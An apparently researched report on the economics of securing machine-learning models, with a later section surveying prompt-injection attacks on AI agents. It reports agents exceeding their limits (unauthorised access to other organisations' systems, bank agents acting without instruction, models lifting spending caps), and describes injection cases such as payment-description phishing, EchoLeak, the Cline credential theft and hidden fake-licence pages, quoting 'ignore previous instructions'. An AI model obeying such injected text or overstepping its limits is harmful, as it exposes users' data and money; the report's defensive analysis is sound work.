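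Keeping the defence secret is nearly free but may achieve little. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats the choice of model as a game between an attacker and a defender. In one version using ImageNet, the defender did best by secretly using an undefended model about 22% of the time. Having to reveal its choice raised the attacker's success by only 0.34 points.

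Retraining can stop an attack from working, because an input designed for the old model may fail on the new one. Raff and colleagues mention retraining every quarter but call it slow. Quarterly retraining would not stop a phisher whose campaign ends within days. A company that retrains on data from the public also gives attackers a new chance to poison the model each time.

Their most useful proposal may be to audit a random sample of predictions, which would provide the missing estimate of p. By the rule of three, if experts check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks. But the experts must be able to tell attacks from ordinary errors. A model with 95% accuracy will make about 150 errors in 3,000 predictions. If nobody can tell which of those an attacker caused, the audit shows only that successful attacks are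 probably no more than about 5% of predictions.

For malware, a lighter technical defence may also be enough. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares one with adversarial training. Attackers succeeded 34.4% of the time against the lighter defence and 28.6% against adversarial training, but the lighter defence cost an estimated $401,000 less a year and detected slightly more malware. Adversarial training would be worth the extra money only for a company that would lose more than about $6.9 million a year if every attack succeeded.

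### Who should invest in robustness?

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models. They advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, make only the riskiest models robust, and reduce the remaining risk by changing how people use the models. They think hospitals can wait, because criminals currently earn more from ransomware than from attacking models.

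They add that a defence designed for a specific problem can be stronger and cheaper than a general one. For instance, an attacker can pad a malicious file with harmless content but can't remove the part that does the damage. *More Is Never Less* (2026) develops malware detectors for this type of attack, using models in which extra content cannot make a file look safer. The study of payment data similarly trains models against the changes that an attacker could afford. Successful attacks were then unprofitable unless the attacker spent more than the defender had assumed, but the attacker's profit was high if the defender had badly underestimated the attacker's budget.

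### How much should a company spend?

Choosing between defences leaves open how large the total budget should be. A well-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, an attempted attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing extra, and spending an amount x lowers this to S(x, v). If L is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the loss from a success, the expected loss without extra spending is vL, and the company should choose x to maximise

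[v − S(x, v)] × L − x.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar spent on security reduces the risk of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of functions relating spending to that risk, they prove that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without the spending.

In one of their examples, L is $400,000, an attempt is certain to succeed without extra protection, and each additional $100,000 spent lowers the probability of success, first to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The first $100,000 saves $200,000. The second saves only about $67,000, so the company should stop at $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. If v were 25%, the expected loss would be $100,000 and the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar.

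The rule is a useful check on people who sell security. A company that expects to lose £30,000 a year to attacks on its models should be suspicious of a proposal to spend more than about £11,000. According to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), Gordon, Loeb and a colleague recently applied the rule to threats from AI and still advise that spending generally stay below 37% of the expected loss.

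But the 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a case that satisfies all the original assumptions and requires spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have since shown that the limit holds for many other forms of S. However, nobody knows which form describes attacks on machine learning models.

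Two of the original assumptions fit robust training badly. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, and they assume a company can buy protection in small increments. A robust model is closer to a single large purchase. If a £10,000 defence would eliminate an expected loss of £15,000, the company should buy it, even though it costs 67% of that loss.

### Robust training, risk assessment and monitoring

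Robust training makes the model perform worse every day, whereas a risk assessment only takes some staff time, so an assessment can be worthwhile even when robust training isn't. It is worth paying for if it has a good enough chance of changing what the company does. Suppose an assessment costs £2,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing a weakness with an expected loss of £100,000, which the company could eliminate by spending £5,000 to limit access. The assessment is then worth 5% of £95,000, or £4,750, so the company should pay for it. A small shop whose chatbot could never cost it more than £1,000 shouldn't pay £2,000 for the same assessment.

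Most of the companies in the interview studies had skipped both the assessment and the robust model. Raff and colleagues give a typical company a good reason to skip the robust model, but not the assessment, because a company can't use their equation without estimating p and r.

Monitoring matters for the same reason. Suppose a company with a cost ratio of 100 decides against a robust model because its audits suggest that one input in 10,000 is an optimised attack. That decision is right if the robust model available to it performs like the average one on ImageNet. If the rate later rises to one in 500, the robust model becomes the better choice, but a company that has stopped auditing its inputs will keep using the ordinary one.

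## Who bears the loss when a company does not defend?

A break-even calculation like the one by Raff and colleagues includes only what an attack costs the company that owns the model. Customers and strangers may lose money too, but the company has no financial reason to count their losses unless somebody makes it pay for them. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

When an email provider's filter misses spam, the recipients bear almost all of the loss from the wasted time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, describes a campaign in which spammers sent 350 million messages and made $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the American minimum wage of the time.

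The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. He expected trouble wherever the people who can protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. In one example, which he credits to the economist Hal Varian, attackers take over home computers and use them to flood websites with traffic. An owner might spend $100 to protect his own machine, but he is unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

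### A supplier with 400 customers

Suppose a supplier sells the same fraud-detection model to 400 online shops. Each year there is a 2% chance that criminals find a way past it, which then works at every shop. A defence that prevents this costs $60,000 a year.

| Who loses | Loss from one attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Each shop | $20,000 | $400 |
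| All 400 shops | $8 million | $160,000 |

The supplier won't pay $60,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. But the defence would save the supplier and the shops a combined $170,000 a year, so as a group they are worse off without it. Even if it stopped only half of these attacks, it would save them $85,000, which is more than it costs.

The shops could in principle solve this themselves, since the defence costs $150 per shop and saves each of them $400. No shop would pay the whole $60,000, and each would rather let the other 399 pay, but the supplier could get around that by raising every shop's price by $150. A harder problem is that shops can't tell whether the supplier has built the defence, so the supplier could raise the price and keep the money without building it.

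Anderson explains the result with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which. Buyers first offer about $2,000, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000 because only bad cars are left. In the same way, shops that can't recognise a defended model won't pay extra for one, so a supplier that defends its model can't recover the cost.

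Better information would help customers. One engineer told Kumar and colleagues that he didn't expect any system to be immune to spoofing, but he needed to know how well it would perform and how it might fail. The researchers suggest that suppliers open "transparency centers", secure sites where customers can inspect a system, as Kaspersky and Huawei have done for ordinary software. A small shop, unlike a bank with its own specialists, could not make good use of such a visit.

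Externalities also affect how much a company spends. In the example from Gordon and Loeb, a company that stands to lose $400,000 should spend $100,000 on security. If the same attack would cost its customers another $3.2 million, the amount x that minimises everyone's costs is the one that minimises

$3,600,000 / (1 + x/100,000) + x,

which is $500,000. By stopping at $100,000, the company saves itself about $267,000 but leaves its customers about $1.07 million worse off.

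Sometimes the externality is negative, and a company spends too much on defence. If a bank's new defence merely diverts fraudsters to another bank, most of its gain comes at the other bank's expense. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to allow for such diversion. Diversion probably matters most for mass crime, where attackers don't care whom they rob, and much less for spying aimed at one company's secrets.

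### Shared models and datasets

The supplier of a fraud model has customers to lose, but the publisher of a free dataset may lose nothing. A publisher who adds cryptographic hashes does the work and gets the complaints when software rejects a harmlessly resized picture, while the benefit goes to developers the publisher has never met. To their credit, six of the ten maintainers whom Carlini and colleagues warned still added hashes.

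Developers could check the data themselves, but it would be wasteful for 1,000 developers to spend $500 each if the publisher could secure the dataset once for $5,000. This is a reasonable case for public money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, recommends public investment in security measures that single companies can't justify commercially. The participants rated a free collection of tools and guidance as the most cost-effective priority. Some members of the team disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but a free collection of tools would not obviously make those companies money.

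Some of the customers Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the supplier handles security. This assumption makes the problem worse, because a supplier has less reason to defend a model if nobody asks about it. It may still suit the person who makes it, even though a supplier's reputation does not protect the company. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, since this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

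Suppliers may also rush their products to market. When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first company to attract users tends to win, and Anderson calls it "perfectly rational" to ship early and fix the product later. This argument applies better to a platform that other companies build on than to a fraud model that a shop can quickly replace.

### When the protection costs more than the attack

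Herley concluded that people who ignore security advice are usually right. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is 360 seconds per user per year, so advice that takes each user more than about one second a day to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. Users also bore little of the financial loss. American rules generally limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days, and several large banks promised to refund everything.

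Herley's argument depends on an estimate of the harm, and he admits that data on the frequency and severity of attacks are scarce. The argument is also strongest against advice that gives everyone an extra daily task. When a bank automatically blocks suspicious transfers, most of its customers spend no time on it.

An externality is a good reason to make a company count other people's losses, but that doesn't mean any particular defence is worth buying. Suppose a regulator makes 10,000 companies spend $20,000 a year each on testing and documenting their models, for a total of $200 million a year. If attackers would otherwise cause 20 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, including outsiders' losses, the rule costs ten times as much as it could save.

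### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). The technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but they must address data poisoning, poisoned components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality only "where appropriate".

Under this wording, a provider could still argue, as Raff and colleagues do, that controls around the model are enough, so not every provider would have to build a robust model. But it would have to consider the question, which many companies never have. It also couldn't dismiss a risk because its customers would bear the loss. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and doesn't limit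 this to harm to the provider. Technical standards will largely determine what counts as appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to inform those standards by connecting the legal terms to machine learning research.

The larger weakness of Article 15 is that it covers only "high-risk" systems, meaning the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The list expressly excludes financial fraud detection and face checks that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and it doesn't include spam filters or ordinary malware detectors. These are the systems that people are best known to have evaded, so Article 15 would not help the 400 shops.

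The high-risk requirements of the European Union's AI Act don't apply to anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the system more secure.

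Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, within two to 15 days according to the law firm Jones Walker. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it applies from 2 August 2026, well before the other duties. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions, and every high-risk system on sale today counts as older. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet either. On a plain reading, Article 73 therefore seems to bind hardly anyone before December 2027, though a court might see it differently.

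Even then, many attacks won't qualify as serious incidents, which must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A fraud as large as the $77 million fraud at the Chinese tax office might count as serious harm to property, but a thousand small frauds might not.

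There is a good economic case for compulsory reporting, because a company that reports an attack risks its reputation while the benefit goes to others who can fix the same weakness. That would explain why most respondents to HiddenLayer's 2026 survey supported mandatory disclosure even though many had withheld reports themselves. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) point to aviation, where rigorous study of incidents has reduced casualties over time. They also found that a new MITRE collection, which relies on submitted reports, had four entries in June 2024.

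Two other parts of the Act deal with supply chains. Article 25 requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to give its provider the information and technical access needed to comply, and the 2026 regulation adds fines for breaches. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Their publishers have the weakest incentives to secure them, but fining volunteers would probably just reduce the supply of free datasets. Article 55 places separate security and reporting duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the 2026 regulation did not postpone these. They may matter more to an ordinary company than Article 15 does, because a defence added by a model's developer can protect everyone who builds on the model.

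### Liability and insurance

If the law made the supplier of the fraud model pay for the shops' losses, the supplier's expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $170,000, and it would buy the $60,000 defence without a regulator requiring it. The best evidence for this comes from cash machines. Anderson reports that when an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

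The comparison covers a few countries that differed in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole difference. Liability gave American banks a reason to buy security that worked, but it didn't make them buy more security than banks in the other countries. This suggests that a company's security budget is a poor measure of how seriously it takes a threat.

Liability works less well against a supplier with little money. If the fraud-model company has only $1 million, it can't lose more than that, however much it owes. Its expected loss is then at most $20,000, so it will again decline the defence.

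The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability because an attacker contributed to the harm. This could matter a good deal for a medical device or a car. But the directive compensates only natural persons, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It wouldn't cover the shops' lost revenue, so they would have to rely on their contracts, which small customers rarely get to negotiate. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for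 negligence over AI.

Insurance could help when the supplier can't pay for its customers' losses. If the supplier had to insure against those losses, an insurer would charge at least $160,000 a year for the undefended model and might charge far less for the defended one. That difference would give the supplier an incentive to defend the model, which liability can't do when the supplier can't pay. An insurer can also employ specialists to inspect models, which would be impractical for each of the 400 shops. But if the insurer charges everyone the same because it can't tell a defended model from an undefended one, insurance weakens the incentive to defend.

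Insurers have moved both to exclude losses from AI and to cover them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that bought the policy. That company then has a stronger reason to take care, but only over losses it would have to pay if it were uninsured. Both changes are too recent for there to be much evidence on whether they lead companies to defend their models better.

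### Security or paperwork?

Sceptics of regulation can also draw on Anderson, who describes what happened when governments began to certify secure products. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme, the government evaluated products it planned to use itself. Under the later European and international schemes, the seller paid a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and so had a reason to choose the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, but the incentive is clear. Under the AI Act, most providers of systems on the Annex III list will assess their own compliance, without an outside laboratory.

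The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS published a compliance checklist for Article 15, also titled *Article 15*. One yes-or-no item is whether the provider has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its model failed the test badly or the test involved no attacker. Still, a company that has to write such a report must at least find out what its model does under those conditions, which is more than most of the companies in the early interview studies had done.

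A strict rule could do more harm than one with no real requirements. Researchers have good benchmarks for accuracy under optimised attack, so a standard might define robustness that way. Providers would then have to train robust models and accept more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A hospital might misread more scans every day to prevent an attack that nobody has tried, while still being vulnerable to a hand-made trick. Standards that require an assessment, access limits, monitoring and a plan for when the model fails would avoid most of these extra mistakes and also help against the simple attacks that criminals use.

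No authority can enforce Article 15 before December 2027, so the effect of enforcement is still unknown. The World Economic Forum's figure for organisations that assess the security of AI tools rose sharply in a year when companies were preparing for the Act, but the law may explain little of the rise, because companies were also buying many more AI tools and reading more about their failures.

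## Have AI agents been attacked in practice?

Researchers have misled AI agents with prompt injections many times, and criminals have begun to try. But so far, very few of these attacks are known to have caused losses.

### How an instruction reaches an agent

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in content that the model reads. For an agent, that content can be anything it fetches while working on a task.

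Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a flaw that their security company, Blue41, found in a test of the Dutch bank's assistant. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the victim later asks to see recent transactions, the assistant fetches the records, including the description, and passes them to the model. The model follows the instruction, and the victim sees a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app.

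The attacker in this example never touched the model or the victim's phone. He only needed to write something that the assistant would later read. Raff and colleagues recommend restricting who can query a model, but that control is much less useful here because an honest customer makes the query and the assistant retrieves the hostile text itself.

Attackers can also hide instructions in web pages, since a page's code can include text that a browser never displays. An email assistant reads messages from strangers. A coding agent reads comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes in a code repository, and on public projects outsiders can often write some of these. Anthropic notes that every page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent encounters is a possible route for an attack. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating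 indirect prompt injections*, an attack may work without the user asking for anything.

Agents that keep notes between sessions can also be attacked with a delay. If a hostile page gets an agent to save a false note, such as a new account number for a supplier, the agent may use that note weeks after the page is gone. Pustozerova and colleagues call this memory poisoning, although it doesn't change the model's training data.

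The harm from an attack depends on what the agent can do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint calls a browser assistant that can only summarise pages "low-risk". Such an assistant can at worst mislead its reader, but an attack on an agent with a company credit card can cost the company much more.

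### Flaws with no known victim

The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

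Pustozerova and colleagues list three similar entries: ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307), and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). Capsule Security found ShareLeak in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The hostile text arrived through a form that outsiders could fill in. None of the three has a publicly known victim either.

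This is partly because, when researchers report a flaw in an online assistant, the supplier can often fix it for every customer at once before publishing anything. When software runs on customers' own computers, criminals can study the update and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. So a serious flaw in an online agent may be disclosed without ever leading to a loss. The flaw still shows that the supplier released a product that an attacker could use against its owner by sending one email, and that outsiders found the flaw before the supplier did.

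Some demonstrated attacks on agents don't use prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The agent's extension started certain tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked. This is an ordinary software fault, and the victim must first install the hostile extension, but the agent's access to the inbox made the fault worth exploiting.

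Spending limits have also failed in tests. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models got around their users' policies and lifted the spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### What is on the open web

Anyone can put instructions for an AI on a web page, and a scan of the web found thousands of cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". After tutorials and news articles were removed, 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages remained. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

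The table shows the main purposes. An injection can have more than one.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 |
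| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Of the last 13, nine asked for the model's hidden instructions and only four asked for secrets. In the copy of the public web, site owners had written about 81% of the injections themselves, and many of these owners wanted AI crawlers to leave their material alone rather than to steal anything.

These injections are also rare. The scan found them on about one page in 124,000, so an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. But agents don't read pages at random, and a criminal can push a page containing an injection up the search results.

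Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections. Across 5,200 trials, the models seldom followed the injected instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main article.

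In a similar scan published in April 2026, Google found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and messages to deter AI agents. A few pages aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It did find 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't say how many pages contained them. If the number was small, a few people could account for the increase.

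Both scans began by searching for known phrases, so they would probably miss an attacker who wrote a plausible sentence, such as a note that invoices over a certain amount go to a new address. They also left out email, private documents and most social media, and an attack like EchoLeak would happen through email. The scans are good evidence that crude injections on public pages are mostly harmless, but rather weak evidence about careful attackers.

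### Scams written for agents

Some attempts are clearly criminal. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden text meant to trick an AI ad reviewer into approving it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published the following March, calls this the first reported case of its kind and lists other pages meant to cause unauthorised payments, data theft and destruction. It also says Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

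Unit 42 grades injections by what the attacker wanted, because defenders seldom see whether an attack worked. This is a sensible way to decide which pages to block, but the grades are a poor guide to expected loss, because an injection graded "critical" may fail against every current model.

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns. One used a website posing as software documentation, which the attacker had filled with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as a routine step in fixing an error, with a card payment link and a cryptocurrency option. The same person had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so the scam didn't depend entirely on agents.

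In the other campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hidden text described the imitation as the official address.

Zscaler tried both sites on 26 models. In the payment test, which used no real money and set no spending limit, four models paid (two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google). In the DeBank test, two models accepted the fake site in some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also showed them the real one.

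Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a test on its own agent. Payments to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet are better evidence, since they are public. The wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that no payment matched the small sum on the website, so it seems that no agent paid that way. We can't tell whether any paid by card, because outsiders can't see those payments. A Zscaler director suspects that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. A low price would also make victims less likely to complain.

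Later accounts of the campaigns went further than Zscaler's report, which identifies no victim. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, says the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from that monitor would therefore include a loss that nobody has shown to have occurred.

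Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that criminals were also advertising tools for this kind of attack for sale on underground forums, and described the methods as "still experimental". Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month for injections hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. News stories in August, including *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), drew on the same Proofpoint research, so they are not independent evidence.

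An advertisement shows that a seller expects to find buyers, but it doesn't show that the tool works, since criminals cheat each other too. The tool rents for $150 a month, so a buyer who ran a scam like the $3 licence would need 50 payments a month to cover the rent, before any other costs. Nothing in Zscaler's report suggests that its scammer received close to that many. A buyer who used the tool to steal one company's passwords could cover the rent much more easily.

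### Attacks that did harm

Two cases with confirmed harm involve software developers. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan described a flaw at Cline, which makes a popular coding agent. Cline used another AI agent to sort bug reports from strangers. An instruction in a report's title could start a chain of steps ending in the theft of the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week later, someone used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's program. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

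The altered version of Cline installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without users' permission. OpenClaw is not malware, so the known harm was mostly inconvenience and clean-up, and nobody has publicly reported a financial loss. But the attacker could have installed something much worse on the same computers. The case also shows that a prompt injection can matter even when the agent itself holds nothing valuable. Cline's agent sorted bug reports, and the attacker used it to get the credentials for publishing software.

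The other case is from August 2025, when attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software. The malware in them searched developers' computers for passwords and keys. If it found a coding agent installed, it also instructed the agent to help with the search. The security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub access tokens among the stolen data. The attack did real harm, but it is better described as using agents than as attacking them, because the malware was already running on the victims' machines and could have searched without an agent.

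Anonymous surveys suggest there are more cases than these. Some victims in IBM's 2026 study blamed prompt injection for expensive incidents, but IBM's figure doesn't separate agents from chatbots.

### Agents that exceed their limits

In some recent incidents, agents did damage without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues mention cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who say that agents have acted independently of their users' instructions.

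These incidents don't belong in a count of attacks on agents, although some had real victims. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the agent attacked someone else's system. Including them would make adversaries look more active than they are. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, since a filter for hostile web pages doesn't stop an agent that breaks its limits unprompted.

Investigators can't always tell an attack on an agent from a malfunction. Suppose a bank sees an agent make a transfer that the customer never mentioned. The agent may have misunderstood its task, or it may have read an injected instruction on a shopping site an hour earlier. The transfer looks the same to the bank either way, and only the agent's own records could show which happened. Some attacks have therefore probably been recorded as malfunctions, and the reverse may have happened in a few cases.

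### What the red-team figures assume

Red teams have tested agents far more thoroughly than criminals seem to have. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* described handwritten prompt injections that extracted private data from one application, and participants in public competitions have since tried the same kind of attack on a much larger scale.

The largest competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and the attackers caused every kind of violation the organisers had set. Contestants could write to the agent directly or plant text in data it would read, and they could see its replies and try again. They competed for $171,800 in prizes,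 but the tools were simulated, so the attacks put no real records or money at risk.

About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. The published rates are higher, at 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones, because the organisers divided successes by user sessions, and one session could include several attempts. The 27.1% is therefore not the chance that a single hostile email would work. The difference between the two rates is more informative, because agents were much worse at resisting instructions in the data they fetched than instructions from the user.

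A later competition tested only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

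The overall attack success rate was 3.2%, almost the same as in 2025, but agents may still have improved because the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure mixes direct and indirect attacks, and the later contest used different models and a stricter definition of success.

Dziemian and colleagues gave contestants more knowledge than most real attackers would have. The contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone who plants text on a website doesn't know which agent will visit, what its user has asked for or what tools it has. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. A determined criminal could make up for some of the missing knowledge by buying the same agent and practising on it.

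Developers now publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed against their own models, and these rates depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The table gives some of the main figures for attacks on agents.

| Test | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, indirect attacks | Successes per user session | 27.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Successes per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% |
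| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards | A single attempt | 17.8% |
| The same | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's test | Success after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 to describe how it tested the model. With safeguards, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. The same model's vulnerability to attack can therefore differ greatly between products.

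These figures also show that repeated attempts are not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 tries, yet attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200 tries. Some situations are evidently much harder to exploit than others, and repetition helps less in those. Similarly, a criminal who sends one message to 10,000 users of the same agent isn't really making 10,000 separate attempts. A message that fails on one copy of the model will often fail on the rest, though one that works may work on thousands.

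The best recent attack success rates are much lower. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if real attacks resemble the tests. In a separate test by Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Opus 5 is still a clear improvement on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else it tested in agent safety.

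OpenAI's results look less complete. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for direct injections and a higher one for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, the same pattern seen in the 2025 competition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to a rate of zero for prompt injection.

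Many companies also run older or cheaper models than the ones in the latest system cards. The four that paid Zscaler's fake licence fee were not the strongest models available in July 2026. A business that chose its model for its low price gets little benefit from Opus 5's results.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between what researchers demonstrate and what attackers attempt has narrowed considerably. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023. By the end of 2025 a scammer was using it on an ad-review system, and by July 2026 criminals were advertising tools for it. Optimised attacks on image models have been public for more than a decade and have no comparable market, probably because they take more skill than prompt injection, where a scammer can write an injection or copy one.

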